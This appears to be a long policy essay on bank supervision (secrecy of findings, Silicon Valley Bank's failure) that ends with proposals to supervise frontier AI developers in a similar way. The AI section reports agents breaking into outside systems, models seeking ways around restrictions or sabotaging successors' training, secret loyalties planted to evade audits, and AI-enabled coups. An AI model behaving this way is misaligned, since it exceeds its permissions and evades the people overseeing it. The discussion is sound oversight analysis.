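Trade secrets and security are another reason for confidentiality. According to American Banker's *Regulators answered half of banks’ data-security asks*, the records banks least want to lose include network diagrams, results of simulated cyberattacks and plans for replacing executives. An agency has little reason to publish a network diagram, but it can remove the diagram and still report that the bank's computer security was poor, preferably after the bank has fixed it. In American banking the agency decides what to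 withhold, whereas Anthropic itself made the redactions in METR's 2026 study of the company.

The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot tell a diligent supervisor from an idle one, because they may hear nothing from either for years. Tarullo thinks that senior officials at the agencies also struggle to judge whether their examiners have understood a bank, and that Congress struggles to judge the senior officials. Inspectors general can read the confidential files, as they did after JPMorgan's losses. But they usually investigate after something has gone wrong, so they learn much less about neglect that happened to cause no loss.

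Confidentiality can also mislead investors. Two banks may report the same capital ratio while examiners privately consider one of them badly run. The Federal Reserve revealed that examiners had taken this view of Silicon Valley Bank when it published the bank's file after its failure in 2023. Defenders of confidentiality reply that securities law already makes banks disclose the underlying facts. The law does make them disclose a large loan loss, but a bank may not disclose examiners' judgement that its management cannot control its risks, which is often the most useful finding in an examination report.

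### When enforcement orders became public

In August 1989 Congress made the agencies publish their final enforcement orders, which they could previously keep confidential. In *Observing Enforcement* (2022), Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy used the change to study how publicity affects supervisors. They compared orders from before and after the new law, looking at when regulators issued them, what they contained and what happened to the banks.

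Once the orders were public, regulators issued more of them and intervened sooner, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about early action. They also relied more on signs of trouble that outsiders could see, and acted sooner in counties where more people read newspapers. Both findings suggest that regulators were thinking about how their decisions would look. The orders also became more complex and included more standard wording, so publication may have made them less informative.

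Uninsured deposits also fell at banks that received orders, especially if the press covered the orders. These banks improved their capital ratios and asset quality, but the ones that failed did so faster. Publicity may have driven away money that recovering banks needed. Regulators under public scrutiny may also have stopped giving hopeless banks extra time, which can reduce the eventual cost to the insurance fund.

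The 1989 law was a response to the collapse of hundreds of savings and loan associations, and it also gave regulators stronger enforcement powers, so some of the extra orders may reflect the crisis or those powers. Kleymenova and Tomy tested for the effects of the crisis and still found the change in regulators' behaviour. Their evidence casts doubt on the claim that publicity always makes supervisors hesitate. It is less relevant to publishing preliminary findings, because an agency issues a formal order only after it has built a case, and by then the bank has often had months or years to respond in private.

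### The Baumeister judgment and the European line

European law also imposes professional secrecy on supervisors, but the EU's Court of Justice has limited it. Ewald Baumeister lost money in Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that ran a pyramid scheme and collapsed in 2005. He asked BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, for its file on the firm, including audit reports and internal memos. BaFin refused, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice whether everything in such a file was confidential.

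In June 2018 the Court ruled that information held by a supervisor is not automatically confidential. It is confidential only if it is not already public and its release would be likely to harm the person who supplied it, a third party, or the proper working of supervision. The Court added that business secrets generally lose their protection after five years, unless the firm can show that they still matter to its commercial position. That presumption does not apply to information about the supervisor's methods and strategy. The Court left it to Germany to apply the test to Baumeister's request.

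That case concerned the directive on investment firms, but the secrecy rule for banks is similar. In September 2018, the Court ruled in a case brought by Enzo Buccioni, a depositor at a failed Italian bank. It held that a supervisor may release confidential documents to someone who needs them to sue over losses from a bank's liquidation. The applicant must give plausible reasons why the documents are relevant, and the authorities must weigh those reasons against the interest in secrecy.

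The practical division between public and secret material is similar on both sides of the Atlantic.

| | United States | Euro area |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test results | Published for each large bank | Published for each of the largest banks |
| A bank's own capital requirement | Published for large banks | Published for most large banks |
| Supervisory rating or score | Secret | Secret for each bank; totals published |
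| Examination reports and findings | Secret | Generally secret |
| Formal sanctions | Final orders generally published | Penalties published, sometimes without the bank's name |

Under the Baumeister test, a supervisor that withholds a document has to connect its release to a likely harm, and some of the supervisor's reasons for withholding it weaken as the document ages. The American exemption has no similar time limit, although an agency must now reasonably foresee harm from releasing a record before withholding it.

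### The American proposals of 2026

Two of the three American agencies want to relax their rules. The FDIC approved a proposal on 25 June 2026, and the OCC followed on 3 August. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that the proposals would generally let banks share examination material with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking permission each time. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* reports that the OCC's version would also let trade associations receive anonymised material to publish in aggregate or use in lobbying. Most of these recipients would have to sign confidentiality agreements.

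The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) presents the changes as a better balance between candour, business efficiency and public accountability. The proposal would also revise the part of the OCC's rule that suggests criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure. The theft statute that prosecutors used against Bansal and Gross would remain, but consultants and prospective buyers would have access to more examination reports, so more people could misuse them.

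The public would gain much less. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the OCC would set a 25-year limit, after which material might lose its special protection. Under that limit, the 2010 finding about JPMorgan's risk policies might have become available in 2035 if the Senate had not already described it. Shareholders in an operating bank would still not learn its rating, though a company negotiating to buy the bank might.

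Both rules were still proposals in early September, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*. The Federal Reserve's 2020 rule was unchanged in July, although Dailey, writing for the trade magazine Bank Director, notes that Bowman has repeatedly suggested reconsidering it. That summer all three agencies promised to notify a bank within 72 hours of discovering a material breach of its confidential information, unless the law prevented them. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told American Banker that banks could not sue to enforce the promise.

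## Silicon Valley Bank's unresolved supervisory findings in 2023

When Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review of how it had supervised the bank, along with many of its examiners' letters. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), officials released this normally confidential material because the failure was exceptional. The reviewers were Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised the bank. They worked quickly and with hindsight, as the preface acknowledges, but they could read the internal files and interview colleagues.

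### How safe bonds became dangerous

The bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. Its customers deposited the money they raised, so it grew with the venture capital boom, from about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion at the end of 2021. At the end of 2022, 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 per cent for the whole industry, according to Tarullo.

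The bank put much of this money into long-term US government bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. The issuers were almost certain to repay, but the market price of such bonds falls when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. The average duration of the bank's securities, a measure of this sensitivity, was 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut their value by roughly 6.2 per cent. At the end of 2021 the bank had $98 billion of bonds that it said it would hold to maturity. A one-point rise would cut their value by about $6 billion, but the capital rules let the bank ignore the loss unless it sold them.

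The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 0.25 per cent in March 2022 to 4.5 per cent that December. By then the market value of these bonds was $15.2 billion below the value in the bank's accounts, and the bank had only $15.5 billion of capital, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The bank could recover the full value by holding the bonds until they matured, but only if depositors left their money in the bank until then.

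| Date | The bank | Its supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Relies on large deposits from investment funds | Issue a finding on liquidity management; rate liquidity 1 |
| 2020 | Passes $100 billion of assets | Cancel five examinations during the pandemic |
| May 2021 | Continues to grow rapidly | Rate the bank 2 overall and its liquidity 1 |
| November 2021 | Holds almost $209 billion of assets by December | Issue six findings on liquidity |
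| March–May 2022 | Starts removing its protection against rising interest rates | Issue three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Falls $18 billion short in its own liquidity test | Cut the overall rating to 3 and liquidity to 2; plan an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Tells its board about its worsening liquidity | Issue a finding on interest-rate models; postpone new ratings |
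| 8 March 2023 | Announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it has sold, and a plan to raise capital | Have the agreement in draft |
| 9 March 2023 | Loses more than $40 billion of deposits | Discuss emergency borrowing with the bank |
| 10 March 2023 | Expects to lose another $100 billion | Close the bank |

### What the examiners noticed

Examiners saw part of the danger in March 2019, when they warned that much of the bank's funding came from venture capital and private equity firms, which might withdraw large sums at short notice. They still gave the bank the top liquidity rating because it had plenty of cash and other ways to raise money. One of their standard measures also made its funding look stable because the measure did not separate large uninsured accounts from ordinary ones.

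Examiners paid less attention to interest rates. The bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that they identified weaknesses in this area from 2020 onwards, but at first gave only written advice or spoken comments. They did not issue a formal finding until November 2022, after the bank had admitted that rising rates would reduce its income.

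Staff in Washington who monitored the whole industry recognised the problem sooner. In June 2022 they listed the bank among those with the largest unrealised losses and warned that it might have to sell bonds at a loss if depositors left. The examiners responsible for the bank did not follow this up. In a letter that August, they treated the bank's large holdings of cash and government-backed bonds as reassuring, without considering how far those bonds had fallen in value.

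### Why they underestimated it

In August 2021 examiners with more experience of large banks began reviewing how the bank managed its liquidity. They found that its internal stress test relied on comparisons with banks that had very different customers, and that it had not properly tested its emergency sources of cash. Supervisors treated these faults in procedure as separate from whether the bank had enough cash. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the review, argues that the two were connected. Without a reliable test, neither the bank nor its examiners could tell how much cash it needed.

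The bank failed an improved version of the test in the summer of 2022. From July, a federal rule required it to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of the withdrawals projected by its own test, and by the end of August it was about $18 billion short. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational", meaning it had enough assets but had not arranged ways to turn them into cash quickly. The review concludes that the bank was apparently breaking the rule and that supervisors should have demanded immediate action.

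In October 2022 management then changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the cash the bank appeared to need by about $13 billion. It had responded similarly to breaches of its interest-rate limits in April, by assuming that depositors would keep their money in the bank for longer. Examiners knew about the October change and planned to assess it in 2023. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning sign. A new risk model at JPMorgan had also made a limit breach disappear in January 2012, and examiners there had not investigated the change in time either.

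### Delays in ratings and enforcement

By the autumn of 2021 the new examiners were considering a lower rating for the bank's governance. Their predecessors had called the bank satisfactory a few months earlier, and officials in San Francisco and Washington decided they needed more evidence to reverse that judgement. They postponed the ratings by six months, and the bank did not receive them until August 2022.

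By that November, examiners had privately agreed to lower the bank's rating for market risk, but there was another delay. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), a letter to the bank's chief executive, postponed the new ratings until early 2023 so that the bank and its parent company would receive theirs together. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, officials at a January meeting still thought the liquidity rating might go up or down, depending on what depositors did. In mid-February, staff told the Federal Reserve's governors that the bank's unrealised losses had equalled 110 per cent of its capital the previous September.

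The planned enforcement agreement moved just as slowly. The August ratings created a presumption that supervisors would seek one, and they began drafting a private memorandum of understanding. Several offices in the Federal Reserve and the California regulator had to review it, and officials also considered waiting for the results of further examinations. It was still a draft when the bank failed. In 2021 supervisors had warned the bank of a similar agreement over its computer systems, but they dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not support it.

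An earlier agreement might not have saved the bank. The draft covered its board, managers, auditors, technology, suppliers and liquidity planning, and improving these would not by itself have reduced the losses on its bonds. The review suggests that supervisors could have demanded temporary limits on the bank's risks in May 2022, but interest rates were already rising, and selling bonds would have turned paper losses into real ones. The best time to make the bank hold shorter-term bonds was in 2021, while deposits were still arriving and supervisors rated it satisfactory.

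### Why the stress test did not help

The bank had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. In June 2021 it became subject to the rules for banks with more than $100 billion of assets, but those rules gave newcomers a long transition period, so its first test was not due until 2024.

An earlier test would probably have missed the bank's exposure to rising interest rates. In the Federal Reserve's severe recession scenarios for 2022, 2023 and 2024, rates fell or stayed very low, as they usually do in a recession, so Silicon Valley Bank's bonds would have gained value. The test might have penalised the bank for earning less on new investments, but its managers were already worried about that. They had removed protection against rising rates partly to protect the bank's income if rates fell.

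Adding a rise in interest rates to the stress test scenario would have helped only partly, because Silicon Valley Bank still would not have had to count losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity. The test also measures capital, and the bank failed when it ran out of cash. Dexia had exposed the same weakness in the European test in 2011. A useful test would have combined higher rates with a withdrawal of uninsured deposits, and assumed that the bank had to sell bonds to repay customers.

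### Was the run too fast for any supervisor?

On 9 March depositors withdrew about a quarter of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, and the withdrawals expected the next day would have brought the total to about 85 per cent. The bank lost more than twice as much in that one day as Washington Mutual did over 16 days in 2008, when depositors withdrew $19 billion. Silicon Valley Bank's customers belonged to a small network of investors and companies, and warnings spread among them through social media.

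The bank was also badly prepared to borrow in an emergency. It did not test its access to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending in 2022 and could not move its bonds to the Fed quickly enough. The review concludes that better preparation probably would not have prevented the failure but might have made it more orderly. Supervisors could do little on the last night, but they had issued their six liquidity findings 16 months earlier, so the speed of the run does not excuse the earlier delays.

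### Did looser rules cause the failure?

A 2018 law relaxed the requirements for medium-sized banks, and the Federal Reserve made further changes when it implemented the law. The Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision of large banks from $50 billion to $100 billion of assets, which delayed that supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Before that supervision began, a smaller team examined the bank, and scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020.

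The review also estimates that, under the old, stricter rules, the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets it needed to cover 30 days of withdrawals in December 2022, and about 17 per cent short by February 2023. It would also have reported $1.9 billion less capital because of losses on bonds it had classified as available for sale, but the much larger losses on its other bonds would still not have counted. These estimates assume that the bank would have made the same decisions under the stricter rules, although it might have changed its business to avoid them.

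The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rapid interest rate increases rather than the 2018 reform. The rate increases did cause the losses, but supervision is partly meant to contain that kind of risk. The rule changes help explain why experienced examiners arrived late and why the bank faced weaker liquidity requirements, but not why supervisors waited so long after November 2021.

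### Supervisory culture and too much process

In interviews for the review, staff gave one reason for the wait, which was that they felt under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to produce more evidence before criticising them. No written policy required this, but they saw it in internal discussions and in how their superiors behaved. The San Francisco Fed usually sought agreement from staff in Washington before it changed a rating, and some of those staff also graded its work. The Federal Reserve reports that they rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision programmes "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022, including the year Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity deteriorated.

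This explanation has limits too. Inspector general reviews found similar delays at Signature Bank and First Republic, the other two large American banks that failed that spring. The FDIC supervised both, so the problem was not limited to the Federal Reserve. Tarullo also observes that the shortcomings lasted several years under leaders appointed by presidents of both parties. He adds that the published reports often do not show whether an examiner raised the right concern and a superior overruled it, or whether nobody raised it.

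Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents the largest American banks, told Congress that examiners had been assertive about the wrong risks, concentrating on procedures, governance and minor problems (House Oversight Committee, 2023). The subjects of the 31 findings open when the bank failed give this argument some support.

| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Technology, data security and outside suppliers | 15 |
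| Liquidity | 6 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 |
| Lending and capital planning | 3 |
| Money laundering and sanctions controls | 2 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

Almost half of the 31 unresolved findings concerned technology, data security or suppliers, and only one concerned the risk that caused the bank's losses. A manager with that many findings to address could easily overlook the most important ones. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General found that examiners had not looked closely enough at the effect of rising rates on the bank's bonds. It recommended that examiners balance their work on risk management with attention to financial indicators.

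But attention to process was sometimes useful. The six liquidity findings covered unrealistic assumptions about deposits and untested sources of emergency cash, both of which mattered when depositors ran. Supervisors went wrong by continuing to rate the bank's liquidity as satisfactory after finding that its method of measuring liquidity was unreliable. The evidence fits an account in which a concern with procedure hid how serious the problem was and, once examiners began to suspect it, the demand for more proof delayed the response. The review warns that nobody can reliably divide the blame on the basis of one failure.

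### Barr and Bowman draw opposite lessons

In his letter introducing the review (Federal Reserve, 2023), Barr wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". He wanted earlier intervention and stricter rules for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size. The Federal Reserve acknowledged in the review that more forceful supervision might burden banks or reduce lending. A 2023 proposal would have made more banks deduct losses on available-for-sale bonds from their capital. It was never adopted, but the agencies included a similar change in a March 2026 proposal that Tarullo considers much more favorable to banks overall.

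Bowman, who took over from Barr in 2025, wants examiners to concentrate on risks that could seriously damage a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve included this view in supervisory principles that took effect at the end of October 2025. Under these principles, examiners should not let procedures and paperwork distract them from such risks. Examiners can still raise lesser concerns as "observations", which do not oblige the bank to act.

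The OCC and the FDIC proposed a formal rule with a similar aim that month. Under their proposal, examiners could generally issue a supervisory finding only for a breach of banking law or for an imprudent practice that had caused material financial harm, or could reasonably be expected to under current or foreseeable conditions.

The Federal Reserve also changed how it rates large bank holding companies, proposing the revision in July 2025 and adopting it in November. These companies receive separate ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Previously, a single deficient rating meant that a company no longer counted as "well managed", which restricted its ability to expand. Under the new system, a company can keep that status with one deficient rating, unless that rating is the lowest available. The Federal Reserve also dropped the presumption that a deficient rating would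 lead to an enforcement action.

Silicon Valley Bank would have fared better under these ratings. In August 2022 its parent company had one deficient rating, for governance and controls, and satisfactory ratings for capital and liquidity. The parent would have passed the new test for a well-managed company, although the bank's own overall rating of 3 would still have counted against the group. The presumption that led supervisors to start drafting an enforcement agreement would not have applied.

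A focus on material risk would have helped once the losses were large. By the summer of 2022, examiners could easily have justified a finding about the $18 billion liquidity shortfall, and they might have spent less time on computer systems. In November 2021, however, deposits were still growing rapidly and interest rates were close to zero. The bank could have argued that serious financial harm was not reasonably foreseeable and that the weaknesses in its stress test deserved only an observation. Examiners had already tried informal advice about interest-rate risk, and the bank had continued to breach its limits.

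## Proposals to supervise AI developers as banks are supervised

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the legal researcher Peter Wills proposes giving public officials powers over the companies that train the most capable AI models, similar to those of Silicon Valley Bank's examiners. The examiners could demand the bank's records and press it to change its business. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already suggested an authority, modelled partly on financial regulation, that could investigate developers on site and revoke their licences. Wills adds an account of when officials should have this kind of power.

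### When supervision is justified

Wills defines supervision by two powers that bank examiners already have, access to private information and discretion in acting on it. Each is weak without the other. For example, an official who can read everything but order nothing can only give warnings. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes today's independent AI evaluators as people who can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

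*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) sets three conditions for giving officials discretion, because they may use it badly. Other kinds of regulation must be unable to do the job, supervision must be able to do it, and the job must matter more than the risks of discretion.

Wills thinks AI developers meet all three conditions. Detailed rules would soon be out of date, lawsuits are poorly suited to harms that fall on a whole society, and voluntary commitments leave each company to decide whether its own model is safe to release. AI might cause immense harm, although Wills accepts that the most serious risks are still speculative. He takes this uncertainty as a reason to begin with supervision, because officials can watch for a danger without restricting a technology that may not pose it.

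The third condition is the hardest to establish. Wills points out that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where companies also know more than officials. These examples show that governments choose supervision for such industries, but not how well it works. The best evidence from banking mostly concerns ordinary loans, which examiners understand far better than anyone yet understands an AI model.

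Under his scheme, a company could not legally train a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless it accepted supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and could then ask for documents or sit in on meetings. They would learn about unannounced capabilities and how developers were using their own models. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay, prohibit or reverse a deployment, order changes to the model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

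A developer can easily reverse a deployment when customers reach the model through the developer's own computers, because it can switch off access. Reversal is nearly impossible once the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, so a supervisor's power to delay release matters much more for such models.

Wills expects supervisors to start gently and become stricter if they find cause. Officials overseeing Silicon Valley Bank found that shift difficult because they wanted more evidence before reversing earlier good ratings. An AI supervisor that had spent two years only sharing good practice could find it just as hard to issue its first order to stop a release.

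Wills concedes that supervision could fail in other ways. Officials might defer to the industry, especially if it offers them better-paid jobs, or use their powers arbitrarily. They might be so cautious that they block useful products, or take on problems that other regulators handle better. Companies might not know what would satisfy them, and spies could target the secrets that supervisors hold. Wills suggests countering deference by rotating supervisors at least every five years, making them wait before they join a company they supervised, and appointing someone to argue against the prevailing view. He would also consider giving several agencies overlapping duties. JPMorgan's two supervisors failed to coordinate their examinations, so such agencies would need a clear record of who is examining what.

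All this requires legislation, but Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest developers could start without it by publishing who in the company has the authority to stop a model. A contract could later give an outsider that authority, and a law could make the arrangement permanent. They note that bank supervision also began by agreement before it became binding. They consider the comparison limited because governments can regulate only within their borders, while AI developers compete worldwide.

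### A permanent team for each developer

Supervisors could use these powers once a year, or only when a company is about to release a model. Governments instead assign staff to monitor each nuclear power station and each of the largest banks all year. The reasons for doing so apply, to varying degrees, to AI developers.

A company can more easily make its report look good when it knows exactly what it must report than when officials can ask for anything at any time. Nobody has measured how much AI developers would game their reports, but they have a lot of money at stake. They are also complicated organisations, and even the people who build their technology understand it poorly, so an inspector might spend most of a short visit learning which systems matter and whom to ask.

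Speed is a stronger reason for continuous supervision. Developers concentrate their safety tests around a model's release, but they can change the model, its tools or its safeguards on any day afterwards. Some of the worst dangers may arise before release, while the company is using a new model to help build the next. The model could interfere with its successor's training, or a thief could copy the weights, and an inspector who came only for the release would arrive too late. Continuous supervision makes timely discovery possible but doesn't guarantee it, as JPMorgan's losing position grew while examiners were on site.

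Such close attention is expensive, so it makes sense only where an accident could do enormous damage and there are few firms to watch. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American companies are at the frontier of AI. If each had a team of 15 to 20, as the largest banks had in 2014, the supervisor would need between 75 and 200 specialists. Even at an assumed $500,000 a year each in pay and overheads, 200 specialists would cost $100 million a year. Ten companies that each spent $1 billion a year on AI research could cover that by paying the supervisor fees, as banks do, equal to 1 per cent of their research budgets.

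Finding the specialists may be harder than paying for the agency. Bullock (2026) notes that Meta has offered some researchers pay packages worth a billion dollars or more, and expects governments to be unable to match private salaries. He still wants governments to reform their hiring, and points to the early successes of the UK's AI Security Institute, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart. Wills hopes that some talented people will accept lower pay for the chance to make important public decisions. Poor recruitment would do more harm to a supervisor that depends on its staff's judgement than to one that only checks whether companies have filed the right forms.

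Not all of these teams would need to work at the company's offices. Nuclear inspectors keep offices at power stations because they have to look at physical equipment, while most of the evidence about an AI model is digital. British bank supervisors already do most of their work from their own offices.

### What a supervisor would need to see

A sensible starting point is to let supervisors see all the evidence that a developer's own safety staff rely on or should rely on. This would leave out some of the developer's most valuable secrets, such as its training algorithms, which would usually reveal little about whether a finished model is safe. A supervisor could check how well the company protects those algorithms without reading them.

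An AI developer's risk documents are the closest equivalent to what a bank examiner reads. They include test results, incident reports, board papers and the company's own assessments of what its models might do. A supervisor could compare drafts with final versions to find out what managers knew before a release and whether anyone had softened a warning. An attacker could use the same documents to find weaknesses that the company had not yet fixed, so the supervisor should take as few copies as possible.

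Interviews can fill the gaps in those papers. An engineer might explain that a test was cut short, or that nobody believed a reassuring result in the final report. Supervisors would have to speak to junior staff without their managers present and protect them from retaliation. The main security risk is that an employee reveals more than the question requires. Supervisors would also need to check what people tell them, because managers can agree on a cover story in an unrecorded conversation. Financial firms limit this by requiring staff to use monitored company channels for business messages.

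Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. These reasoning traces may show that a model realised it was being tested, or that it was looking for a way around a restriction. They are useful evidence, but they may leave out what actually led to the model's answer. They are also commercially sensitive, because a rival could train its own model on them. Developers have already shown some traces to outside evaluators.

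Output logs record what the models did, including when working for the company itself. Two cases from 2026 show why an outsider might want to search them. According to a United Nations panel whose findings Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A supervisor that learned of one company's problem could have asked every developer to make the same search, much as bank supervisors do in a horizontal review. The logs can contain customers' private conversations, so the company would have to remove identifying details first. There would also be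 far too many logs for people to read, so supervisors would depend on search tools that might miss unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

A developer may also keep a version of a model that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Tests on this version show what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. A supervisor could then give the same tasks to the public version to estimate how much protection the safeguards provide. But a model that answers every question about weapons or computer attacks is dangerous, so the tests should run on the developer's computers, with a record of every request.

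For some questions, supervisors would need the weights so that they could study the calculations inside a model, which might reveal behaviour that ordinary questions do not. This is the most dangerous access to give, because a supervisor who copied one set of weights could give away the entire model, whereas the New York Fed employee who leaked to Goldman Sachs passed on documents a few at a time. Supervisors should therefore examine the weights on the company's premises, using machines with no outside connection, and take away only their conclusions. This makes them somewhat less independent, because the company controls the equipment and could in principle give them a different model from the one it uses.

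### Misuse by a developer's own leaders

Tests of AI models often measure whether a model would help a dangerous outsider. A supervisor with access to the company could also check whether the model would help the company's own leaders misuse it. A chief executive might be able to use a new model without the usual safeguards, months before the public knows it exists, and have somebody switch off the logs. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a developer using a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. No test of the public version would reveal this.

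In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group, Tom Davidson and colleagues considered whether a few people could use AI to seize control of a country. Past coups have needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, some of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do the work of these people might remove that obstacle if they obeyed only one leader, if someone had secretly trained them to favour that leader, or if nobody else had systems of similar power.

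Secret loyalties in AI models are particularly hard to find from outside. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted one in small test models. Audits based only on the models' responses mostly missed it, but checks of the training data found the examples that caused it. If larger models behave similarly, supervisors will need to see the training data and a record of who changed it.

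American law guards against self-dealing by bank executives. A bank may not lend to them on better terms than other customers would get, and its board must approve any large loan to one of them, with the borrower taking no part in the vote. An AI developer could apply the same principle by requiring its executives to use models with the same safeguards and logging as everyone else's, and by sending any request for an exception to independent directors.

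Banks also require two people to authorise a large payment. A developer could likewise require two people to approve running a model without safeguards, copying its weights or altering its training data. This protects against a rogue engineer much better than against a chief executive who can dismiss both approvers, so at least one of them should answer to someone else, such as the independent directors.

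American regulators also encourage banks to keep staff in sensitive jobs away from work for two consecutive weeks each year. Many frauds need constant attention, and a stand-in may notice what the absent employee was hiding. Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had avoided taking holidays. Compulsory leave would work less well at an AI developer because AI agents, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. The company would also have to suspend the employee's agents or have a colleague review what they were doing.

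A supervisor could make these controls harder for leaders to override by receiving the access logs directly, so that it could see any gaps, and by talking to security staff in private. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to record each important decision before acting on it, with the name of whoever made it and any objections. The supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary that named anyone who had overridden a warning but not the person who gave the warning.

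But a government that wanted powerful AI for itself could use its inspectors to find out what each developer had, and threaten the licence of any that refused to cooperate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and wants checks on both. A law could require a supervisor to give written reasons for an order and let a court review it quickly. It could also keep the officials who examine models separate from the agencies that might want to use them.

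### Certifying models, or regulating companies

In the same essay, published in June 2026, Amodei proposed a system closer to aviation safety regulation, under which a new aircraft must pass technical tests before it can carry passengers. Models above a computing-power threshold would have to undergo independent testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and promptly report serious incidents.

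This gives officials less discretion than Wills would. They would act at a known moment, on the basis of tests, and only on the four named risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. This would make it easier for a developer to plan around the system and for a court to tell whether officials had exceeded their powers. The system's weakness is that a developer may already be using its model internally before release, whereas an aircraft cannot do much harm before it leaves the ground. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed three months later would cover some of this gap.

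The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses the second arrangement, known as a regulatory market, alongside the registration of advanced models and autonomous agents. In a regulatory market, several private regulators would compete on cost and method while the government checked their results. Some versions are voluntary, and developers that join receive protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. Competition might produce better tests and pay for better staff, but developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, so the quality of oversight would depend heavily on how strictly the government judged the regulators.

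Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, object to any system that applies only to models above a computing threshold. The usual proposed threshold was 10²⁶ operations during training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its performance to the extra computing it used to produce each answer. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding but had almost certainly used less training computation than the threshold. Officials would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing a company used to generate training data. They think a threshold based on dangerous behaviour would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for that behaviour.

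Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than individual models. In their example, the law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or planned to do so in the current one. Many American financial firms face rules based on the firm's characteristics, such as its size, whereas drug regulators approve individual products. A drug maker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking in this respect. A developer might fail to protect a secret algorithm, overlook a saboteur on its staff or quietly abolish an internal safety committee, and testing its models would not reveal any of these failures.

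A company might split itself up to stay below $1 billion, but courts and bank regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more troubled by the objection that, if dangerous capabilities became cheap, a small company could create a serious threat while staying far below the limit. They reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

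Their proposal mainly specifies whom to regulate. It is compatible with oversight ranging from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive, and they do not choose between these. Wills's supervisors could therefore adopt it by using a spending threshold in place of his computing threshold. Release tests could be one of the supervisors' tools, as the stress test is for the Federal Reserve.

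### Judgement without an agreed measure of safety

The main objection to copying bank supervision is that nobody knows how to measure the safety of an AI model. Bank examiners use capital ratios, and nuclear regulators estimate how often a reactor's core would be damaged. An AI supervisor would have test results that experts interpret differently.

Supporters reply that this is a reason to rely on judgement. A supervisor can change her questions as she learns, while whoever writes a fixed rule must know in advance what to measure. Citing Anthropic's own safety policy as evidence, Amodei writes that a likely result of a rigid list of requirements is that the ones that matter very little take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Banking offers some support too, since JPMorgan's agreed measure of trading risk was badly wrong when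 examiners most needed it.

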